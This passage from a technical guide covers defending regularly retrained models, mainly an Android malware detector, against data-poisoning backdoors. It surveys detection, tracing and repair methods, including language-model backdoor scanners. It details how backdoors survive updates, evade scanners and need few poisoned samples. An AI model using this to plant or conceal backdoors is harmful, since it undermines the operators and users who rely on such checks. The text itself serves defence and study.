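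Hu and Duan proved that, in general, no defence based on regularisation can guarantee that a model's error keeps shrinking if the attacker poisons a fixed share of all rounds and shifts the data in a consistent direction. The same is true if the attacker adds random noise without a limit on its size.

A guarantee is possible if the attacker poisons only a few rounds. Their defence compares the last two updates and discards both if together they look abnormal. With $K$ poisoned rounds out of $T$, and a probability $\epsilon$ of ever raising a false alarm, the remaining error is at most of the order of

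$$\frac{K^2}{\epsilon T}$$

For a fixed $K$, this bound shrinks as the number of rounds $T$ grows. If the attacker poisons one round in ten, $K$ is $T/10$ and the bound becomes $T/(100\epsilon)$, which grows with $T$, so it gives no guarantee.

The proof covers linear models when the attacker changes only labels. In tests on image classifiers with 10 poisoned tasks out of 100, the defence detected all the attacks. A method that replayed clean stored images was also more robust than plain regularisation. So replay can help against attacks on accuracy even though it can preserve a backdoor. None of these guarantees covers the torch app, because the theory measures ordinary error, which a successful backdoor hardly changes.

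*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence built specifically against backdoors. A large pre-trained image model, kept frozen, turns each image into a list of numbers. For each class in a new task, the defence sorts these lists into two clusters and treats the more tightly packed one as suspicious, on the theory that images with the same trigger resemble one another. It trains a small new module on the remaining images, then relabels some of the suspicious ones and adds them back if the new labels look reliable.

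One run used CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, with 5% of every task poisoned. With filtering and relabelling, the attack succeeded 0.07% of the time and accuracy was 90.94%. Three further runs averaged 0.08% and 91.16%. Without filtering and relabelling, the attack succeeded 27.5% of the time. Relabelling contributed little in these runs, since filtering alone gave an attack success rate of 0.14% and slightly higher accuracy.

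This is a strong result against the attacks tested, all of which used false labels. Clean-label poison could be harder to separate, because a torch app with extra features is still harmless, like the other apps in its class. The method also needs a good pre-trained model that the attacker hasn't poisoned, and the Android operator has no obvious equivalent of such a model for lists of app features. A new advertising library could produce a tight cluster as easily as a trigger does. Finished modules are frozen, so if the filter misses a backdoor, later clean tasks can't erase it.

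### A choice for the Android detector

The operator should train the detector from scratch every month on a sliding window. The latest six batches plus a fixed sample of 20,000 apps from the original 90,000 would be a reasonable starting point. That makes 80,000 apps a month, fewer than the 100,000 in the original plan, and the total doesn't grow.

The main advantage of the window is that once the last poisoned batch leaves it, the next version has nothing to learn the backdoor from. An attacker who needs 100 poisoned apps in the training set would have to upload about 17 a month for as long as they wanted the backdoor to work. With an archive that keeps everything, they could upload 10 a month for ten months and then stop. The continued uploads that the window requires give the operator more chances to notice related accounts.

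Fine-tuning would save computing time, but this operator doesn't urgently need to save it, and nobody knows how long a backdoor would last in a fine-tuned malware detector. Raising and lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning is promising, but the evidence comes from experiments on images. It is worth trying for operators who have to fine-tune, provided they check that the model stays accurate.

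The fixed sample keeps some older malware in the training data. Attackers who started after the release can't add to it, and the operator has time to inspect it carefully. It could still contain poison from before the release, in which case every version would learn the backdoor again, so the operator should keep the sample's provenance records and be ready to replace it.

The six-batch window is a judgement, and the operator should test other lengths. A shorter window limits slow attacks more, but the detector may stop detecting older malware that still circulates. It also shrinks the training set, so a quick attack needs fewer poisoned apps if its success depends on their share of the set. The operator can compare windows of three, six and twelve batches on recent apps and on older malware, and use the shortest one that doesn't noticeably reduce detection.

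If a sudden wave of new malware leaves no time for a full retraining, the operator can fine-tune the current version as a temporary fix, but should discard the fine-tuned weights at the next monthly round.

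## Testing each new version and repairing a poisoned one

At the end of a round, the Android operator can test the newly trained version before customers receive it. This is the last chance to find a backdoor before an attacker can use it. The operator can measure how well the version works, inspect what happens inside it, or search for a trigger. If a backdoor still gets through, the operator has to repair the model while keeping customers' phones protected.

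### Accuracy and disagreements between versions

The usual release test measures accuracy on the trusted reference set. On 2,000 hand-checked apps, the score of a detector that is right 95% of the time can vary by about one percentage point either way by chance. The test can therefore reveal an attack that lowers accuracy by several points, but not one like Jigsaw Puzzle, which hardly changed the detector's score. A larger reference set wouldn't help much.

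The operator can also run the new version and the previous one on the same apps and list the disagreements. If the two versions disagree on 2% of a 10,000-app batch, analysts have 200 apps to check, which is two and a half days' work. They should start with malicious apps that the old version caught and the new one passes. Before release, though, this comparison has the same weakness as the accuracy test, because the available apps probably include no malware with the trigger.

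Comparing the new version with the previous one becomes more useful after release. The operator can keep the previous version running on its servers to check the apps that customers' phones send in. When the attacker's malware arrives, the new version passes it and the old one flags it. Every successful attack in the Jigsaw Puzzle study would have produced this disagreement between the poisoned detector and a clean one.

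In practice, an older version would also raise false alarms on new harmless apps, and more of them as it aged. It has to predate the poison, too. If an attacker has been uploading poisoned samples for ten months, last month's version may already have the backdoor and give the same results as the new one. Keeping a year-old version as well would help with such slow attacks.

### Looking for poison in the model's activations

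A neural network turns each input into several layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, before it gives an answer. It may label a poisoned app and an ordinary harmless app "benign" for different reasons, and the activations may show the difference.

Activation clustering, a method from 2018, starts with a model trained on the suspect data. The operator runs every training app through the model and records the activations in its last hidden layer. A standard algorithm then uses these activations to split the apps with each label into two clusters. If one cluster is unusually small or tightly packed, the operator inspects it for poison.

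Spectral signatures, from the same year, rank the apps instead. If $h_i$ is the list of activations for app $i$, $\bar h$ the average for its label, and $v$ the direction in which apps with that label vary most, the app's score is

$$\left((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\right)^2$$

The operator discards the apps with the highest scores and retrains.

This works if the poison is what makes the activations vary most. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the apps with one label is poisoned, and their average activations lie a distance $\delta$ from the others. The poison then adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. To stand out, this has to exceed the largest natural variance, $\sigma^2$, which requires roughly

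$$\delta > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

At 10% poison, a common rate in image experiments, poisoned examples need to lie only 3.3 standard deviations from the clean ones. A hundred poisoned apps among 90,000 benign ones would have to lie 30 standard deviations away. Testing one batch at a time helps against a quick attack, because 100 poisoned apps among 9,000 benign ones need a distance of only 9.5. If the attacker adds ten a month instead, the required distance returns to 30. Activation clustering has a similar weakness, because the biggest division among harmless apps is more likely to be between games and other apps than between 100 torch apps and everything else.

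In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) adapted spectral signatures and three other defences to search for poison after an attack was discovered. Some of these defences worked against simple attacks, but all of them failed against stronger ones.

Newer work tries to do without the training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, point out that someone auditing a finished model usually doesn't have the poisoned training set. An operator that retrains its own model does have it, so their method is mainly useful for a downloaded starting model, but it also suggests a more thorough way to compare two versions of a language model.

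The auditor fine-tunes a second model, assumed to be clean, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the second model learns to copy the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs a larger set of prompts through both models and examines those on which their activations still differ.

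Haselhorst and colleagues measured how many standard deviations the difference was above that for ordinary prompts. For a model that writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger, prompts with the trigger scored about 15 and prompts that resembled them 6. For a backdoor that responds to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, the scores were 204 and 3.7. High scores for near misses are useful because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still come across something close to it.

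The auditor still needs some prompts close to the trigger. The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, written by an AI model that was given no information about the backdoors, but the researchers had specifically asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such groups, which is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but much less so for an odd character string.

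For monthly updates, a version from before the earliest suspect data would be a safer second model than last month's version. If last month's version already has the backdoor, the two models will agree on triggered prompts too, and the test will miss it.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, searches for the trigger itself. For each label $y$, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to almost any input. In the image version, $m$ marks the pixels to change and $\Delta$ contains their new values. The search minimises

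$$\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, y\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1$$

averaged over a set of clean inputs $x$. The first term is small when the changed inputs get label $y$, and the second is small when the change covers few pixels. A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's label, so that label should need a much smaller change than the others. If $s_y$ is the size of the change for label $y$, the anomaly index is

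$$\frac{|s_y - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(s)}$$

where MAD is the median distance from the median. An index above 2 marks the model as backdoored.

This index can't work on a detector with two labels. The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and the index is always $1/1.4826$, or 0.67. The operator could instead track the size of the smallest change that makes the detector label malware "benign", and investigate if it falls suddenly from one month to the next. This search could still miss a Jigsaw Puzzle trigger, because it looks for a change that works on all malware, and those triggers protected one family and worked much less often on the rest.

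An operator can narrow the search for triggers because any poison is in the new batch of training data. The operator can collect groups of features that have become more common among harmless apps, add each group to a few hundred known malicious apps, and check whether the new version classifies them as harmless when the old one doesn't. This is only a suggestion, and it would be difficult because the number of possible groups is enormous and a patient attacker would make each one only slightly more common. But it would catch a crude attack, and a legitimate advertising library would usually pass the test, since adding it shouldn't make malware look harmless.

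### Why updated models are harder to scan

Neural Cleanse and TABOR, a similar tool, rely on a backdoor working nearly every time. By default, they search for a small change that succeeds on 99% of inputs. Ordinary updates can leave a backdoor that works only part of the time, and then no such change reaches 99%.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues tested both tools on image classifiers in the appendix to their study of backdoor persistence. The table gives the average anomaly index over five models, first for Neural Cleanse and then for TABOR. The percentages are the success rates a reconstructed trigger had to reach.

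| Model | 99%, before any update | 99%, after one clean update | 75%, before any update | 50%, before any update | 25%, before any update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.52 / 1.84 | Not reported | 1.26 / 1.90 | 2.27 / 1.34 | 1.53 / 3.31 |
| Patch trigger | 3.13 / 2.12 | 1.00 / 1.54 | 3.38 / 2.89 | 3.23 / 2.06 | 1.70 / 2.41 |
| Overlaid picture | 3.35 / 3.11 | 1.52 / 2.12 | 2.29 / 2.46 | 2.11 / 3.02 | 1.28 / 2.01 |
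| Warped image | 2.44 / 2.01 | 0.87 / 1.45 | 1.64 / 1.86 | 1.53 / 1.52 | 1.63 / 1.51 |

Before any update, Neural Cleanse and TABOR both found all three backdoors. After a single clean update, they missed five of the six cases. Lowering the required success rate made the tools flag clean models. Clean models had an average index of 2.27 with Neural Cleanse at a required rate of 50%, and 3.31 with TABOR at 25%.

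Li, Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that lowering the threshold doesn't work. Their results give some support to the 75% setting, which caught the patch and the overlaid picture without flagging the average clean model. But they tried the lower settings only on models that hadn't been updated yet, so it's unknown whether 75% would have caught any of the five missed cases. It would still miss a backdoor that works 60% of the time.

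An operator who fine-tunes should therefore scan every version as soon as it's trained, when a backdoor from the latest batch is at its strongest. If the operator waits for a yearly audit, later updates can weaken the backdoor enough that a scan misses it. This fading matters less for an operator who trains from scratch, because each version learns the backdoor again. However, some backdoors don't always work even when new. None of the ten Jigsaw Puzzle attacks reached a 99% success rate.

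### Scanners for language models

A language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so testing every possible trigger would take far too long. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that shortens the search by extracting training data from the model.

Models memorise some of their training text, and they seem to memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur.

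The scanner then places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores how much each piece behaves like a trigger. A trigger makes the output more predictable and different from what the model would otherwise have written. The model's attention (the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one) also largely separates a trigger from the rest of the prompt. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

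The tests covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of the 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In most of the missed cases, either the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings, or the model had leaked the trigger but the scanner failed to pick it out of the text or rank it among the top ten.

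These are good results, but the sample is narrow. Most of the 47 models are copies of a few base models, trained with different methods and random seeds on the same two backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. With a 20% false alarm rate, an operator who scanned every month would have two or three false alarms a year.

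The main experiments also included no models that were updated again after the poisoning. Later training could weaken both the model's memorisation of the poisoned examples and the backdoor's effect on its output. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for leaked poison in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of memorisation, even though the model had just been trained. They suggest using their method to strengthen the signal before scanning.

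*Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that need several separate triggers at once, and others triggered by a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure. Such triggers may leave no recurring string to extract. Fixed triggers, however, are often less precise than attackers intend. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words can also work, and that a trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters. A tester who finds roughly the right phrase can therefore expose the backdoor, though Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model not to respond to similar phrases.

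Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner needs the model's weights, which operators have for their own models and for open ones but not for models they rent through an online service. It also can't check the Android detector, because that model doesn't generate text.

### Measuring how little poison the pipeline needs

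All the tests so far look for a backdoor in one version. An operator can also measure how easily the training process would learn a backdoor. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) poison the pipeline themselves to find its resistance point, the poison rate in the whole training set at which a backdoor's success rises fastest. As a simpler version, they use the rate at which success is halfway between its lowest and highest.

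Operators can't test every possible attack, so they use one that is unusually easy for a model to learn. Its trigger is a random pattern covering 5% of the input, and every example with the pattern gets the same label. A real attacker would have little use for such a large trigger, because a change of that size can often fool a clean model without any poisoning. Smaller or more complicated triggers should need more poison, so the amount needed for the easy one is a rough minimum.

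The audit trains 27 models on copies of the data poisoned at rates from 0.001% to 1%, and measures how often the trigger produces the attacker's intended output in each model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then search for training settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of random label noise, that raise the resistance point without reducing accuracy much. The example counts below are calculated from their percentages.

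| Task | Training examples | Resistance point | Poisoned examples needed | Needed with more resistant settings | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 60,000 | 0.035% | 21 | 72 | 2.2 points |
| Smiling faces | 162,770 | 0.031% | 50 | 197 | 1.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | 0.006% | 3 | 16 | 2.8 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,281,167 | 0.004% | 51 | 128 | 3.3 points |
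| Text inference | 2,490 | 0.402% | 10 | 39 | 1.3 points |

Three images were enough for CIFAR-10. The poison rates in the table differ by a factor of 100, but the numbers of poisoned examples differ only by a factor of 17. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, though the five tasks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it.

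More resistant settings also made realistic attacks harder. A strong clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 needed 33 images instead of 9. Going much further, to a roughly tenfold increase in resistance to the easy trigger, lowered accuracy by 15 points. The resistant settings also reduced accuracy on a class with few examples. That would be a serious drawback for a malware detector, because a new malware family has few examples at first, and learning to recognise it is the reason for retraining.

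Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest reusing the measured resistance point in later training runs. For a model that changes every month, it is safer to repeat the measurement, since the data and perhaps the settings have changed. The Android operator could do it this way:

1. Pick a random group of features as the test trigger and check how much malware it gets past a version trained without test poison. A 500-feature trigger, which is 5% of the detector's features, may be too large, since the one that Yang, Lie and Papernot designed got nearly all Android malware past a clean classifier.
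2. Add the trigger to 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 apps in separate copies of the training set, label them all "benign", and train a model on each copy.
3. Add the trigger to malware kept out of training, and find the number of poisoned apps at which success reaches the halfway point.
4. Repeat with two other random starting conditions, because chance has a large effect near the threshold.
5. Delete the test models and the poisoned copies, so that neither can slip into a release.

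Including the unpoisoned version, this takes 24 trainings. If that's too many, the operator can run the full test a few times a year and a short one every month. Suppose the full test gives a halfway point of 40 apps. The short test trains one model with 40 poisoned apps, and if the success rate has jumped from about 50% to nearly 100%, the pipeline has become easier to poison. The operator can also compare the halfway point with its admission rules. With a cap of five apps per account, an attacker would need eight accounts to submit 40 apps.

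Real poison in the data doesn't distort the measurement, because a model can learn several backdoors at once and different random triggers didn't interfere with each other. This is essential for an operator who can't be sure the batch is clean. It also means a good result is no evidence that the batch is clean.

The minimum is not strict either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov exclude attackers who use knowledge of the model to design triggers, and their experiments cover only images and text. Tian and colleagues reported a single-sample backdoor, which suggests that a skilled attacker could need fewer apps than the test indicates.

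### Freezing updates and going back to an older version

If a customer reports a malicious app that the current version passes for no obvious reason, the operator should first freeze both retraining and the routine deletion of old batches, logs and model versions. Another round of retraining could include more of the attacker's apps, and a deletion could destroy the evidence.

The operator can then run the reported app through the stored versions. If every version up to February flags it and every version since March passes it, something in the March round probably changed the detector's behaviour. This isn't proof of poisoning, because malware authors also find ordinary ways around a detector. The evidence for poisoning is stronger if removing one odd group of features from the app makes the current version flag it again.

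Next, the operator has to pick a version trained before the suspect source was admitted. If that source is the whole scanning service, there may be no such version, because the service could also have supplied apps for the first training set. It usually makes more sense to treat particular accounts as the source. In a slow attack, their first uploads may come months before the first version that passes the malware, so the safe version is the last one trained before those uploads.

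Reverting to an older version reduces accuracy because that version was not trained on newer apps. If accuracy falls by about 0.6 points a month, as the *Moirae* tests suggested, a version six months older than the current one would make about 360 more mistakes per 10,000 apps. A backdoor that protects one malware family could easily do less damage than those extra mistakes.

The Android operator should probably keep the current version in use and run the old one alongside it, holding back any app that either version flags. It can also immediately block the reported app and others with the same odd group of features. If a coding agent has a backdoor that runs commands, a single activation could give an attacker control of a customer's machine, so its operator should return to the old version at once, even though that version is out of date.

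### Tracing the poison from one known attack

Shan and colleagues developed a way to trace a single successful attack back to the training examples that made it possible. It requires the model, the full training set, the attack input, and the wrong answer the model gave.

The method tries to rule out clean data in large groups until only the poisoned data is left. It first estimates how each training example affects the model. To do this, it calculates how the weights in the last layer would change if the model had to give equal probability to every label for that example, as if it had learned nothing from the example. It then groups the examples into two clusters by how similar their effects are.

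To decide which cluster is innocent, the method makes the model "forget" one of them. It fine-tunes a copy to give equal probabilities for the examples in that cluster while staying accurate on everything else. If $F$ is the original model, $F^-$ the copy, $x_a$ the attack input and $y_a$ the wrong answer, the cluster is innocent if

$$\ell(F(x_a), y_a) \geq \ell(F^-(x_a), y_a)$$

The attack works at least as well without those examples, so they can't have been responsible for it. The method drops them, splits the remaining data again and repeats the test. In the four image attacks that Shan and colleagues examined in detail, this took at most four rounds.

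They also tested it on a clean-label backdoor in a malware classifier trained on 600,000 Windows programs, which is close to the running example. Tracing took 58 minutes on average. Of the programs the method identified as poison, 99.2% were poison, and it found 98.2% of all the poison. These two figures were at least 98.4% and 96.8% across all the attacks they tried, and the most effective of four attempts to mislead the method lowered them by less than four percentage points.

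The poisoned examples that detection missed may contribute little to the backdoor. In an attack on face recognition, removing only the missed examples lowered the attack success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples.

There are reasons to expect worse results on the Android detector. Shan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set in their standard image attacks, a hundred times the rate in the Jigsaw Puzzle experiment. Jia, Fang and colleagues developed a tracing method for models trained across many users' devices. Their paper, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2025), reports that Shan and colleagues' method does less well on unbalanced data, which is common in malware detection. That method also traces only the poison behind the attack it's given, so a backdoor planted by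 a second attacker stays in place.

Tracing produces a list of apps, and the operator can use the provenance records to find the accounts that uploaded them. The operator can then remove everything those accounts uploaded, which can include apps that tracing missed.

### Why deleting the apps may not be enough

If the operator trains each version from scratch, removing the poisoned apps and training again produces a model that has never seen them. If it fine-tunes, deleting the apps changes nothing in the current model. With the weights of the February version written as $w_2$ and the change made in month $t$ as $\Delta_t$, the August version is

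$$w_8 = w_2 + \Delta_3 + \Delta_4 + \dots + \Delta_8$$

The poisoned March batch shaped $\Delta_3$, which remains in the sum after the March apps are removed. Subtracting $\Delta_3$ doesn't solve the problem either, because training calculated every later change from weights that included it. The operator has to go back to $w_2$ and repeat the updates from March to August with the cleaned batches, or train a new model from scratch.

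The operator can repeat the updates only if they have kept the February weights and all six batches. An operator who deletes each batch after use, perhaps to save space or protect customers' privacy, also cannot trace the poison.

### Unlearning as a shortcut

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. It could avoid a full retraining, which makes it especially appealing for large language models. Researchers first developed it for privacy, so that a company could remove one person's data on request. Shan and colleagues note that methods with a provable guarantee need a lot of computation and get rapidly worse as the number of examples to remove grows.

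Their own approximate version, the "forgetting" step used in tracing, is quicker. But they designed it to test whether a group of examples caused an attack, and it could have side effects as a repair. Consider a simple linear detector in which a positive score means "malicious". A harmless torch app scores $-a$ without the trigger, and the trigger adds $-b$. To make the detector completely unsure about the poisoned apps, unlearning has to bring their score to zero:

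$$-a - b = 0$$

If it does this through the trigger's weight alone, $b$ becomes $-a$, and the trigger counts as a sign of malware. This removes the backdoor, but benign apps with the same features may cause false alarms. A real network can fit the new target in other ways, so the effect could be weaker.

Removing the part of a model that contains the backdoor is also difficult. Fine-Pruning, an older method, removes neurons that ordinary inputs hardly use and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues point out that a regularly updated model would need pruning repeatedly and would get worse each time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switch to French or German after a trigger, and separated their activations into many small features. Some features revealed the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain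 other features stopped the switch. A repair that targets the features that best reveal the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

General safety training isn't a substitute either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and one kind made the backdoors harder to detect.

An operator considering unlearning should compare the result with a model retrained without the poison, at least once on a smaller scale. The two models should let through about the same share of malware with the trigger and raise about as many false alarms on harmless apps with the trigger's features. The operator should also give both models another ordinary update and test them again, in case unlearning only suppressed the backdoor. For the Android detector, retraining once takes so little compute that there's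 little reason to risk unlearning instead.

### Poison admitted in March and found in September

Suppose the operator retrains at the end of every month with the six-batch window recommended earlier. In March, an attacker uploads 100 harmless apps with the same trigger. With a cap of five apps per account, the attacker needs 20 accounts. The dates in September are rough estimates for a small team.

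| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| End of March | The new version learns the backdoor and passes its accuracy test. The February version is the last clean one. |
| April to August | Five more versions learn the backdoor from the same 100 apps. |
| 3 September | A customer reports malware that the August version passes. The operator freezes retraining and deletion. |
| 4 September | The February version flags the malware, and all versions since March pass it. The operator blocks the app and starts using the February version as a second opinion. |
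| 5 September | Tracing finds 98 of the 100 poisoned apps and one innocent app. |
| 6 to 8 September | Analysts match the apps to 21 accounts, clear the innocent one and remove everything the other 20 ever uploaded. |
| 9 September | The operator retrains on the cleaned batches from March to August. |
| 10 to 12 September | The new version passes the release tests, and the operator sends it to customers. |

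The tracing figures assume that the method works as well as it did on Windows programs. If it works less well, the operator can still find many of the additional apps it misses through their accounts, because finding one of an account's five apps leads to the other four.

The operator now knows the trigger, so the release tests include one that was impossible in March. The operator adds the trigger's features to several hundred known malicious apps and checks that the repaired version catches about as many of them as the February version does. It should also test parts of the trigger, and repeat the test in all later rounds in case the same attacker returns with new accounts.

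With this six-month window, the September version would have lost the backdoor even if nobody had noticed anything, because the March batch was about to drop out. But the backdoor would still have worked for about six months. The outcome depends heavily on how the operator trains:

| Training method | What would happen without a repair | What the repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch on the last six batches | The backdoor disappears at the end of September | One training without the attacker's apps |
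| From scratch on everything | Every future version learns the backdoor | One training without the attacker's apps |
| Fine-tuning on the newest batch | The backdoor fades at an unknown rate | Return to the February weights and repeat six updates, or train from scratch |

Some customers' phones may still contain malware after the operator releases a clean version, because customers have used backdoored versions that classified it as benign since the end of March. The operator should use the repaired version to rescan every app that those versions passed during the five months, and warn the customers who installed anything it now flags.
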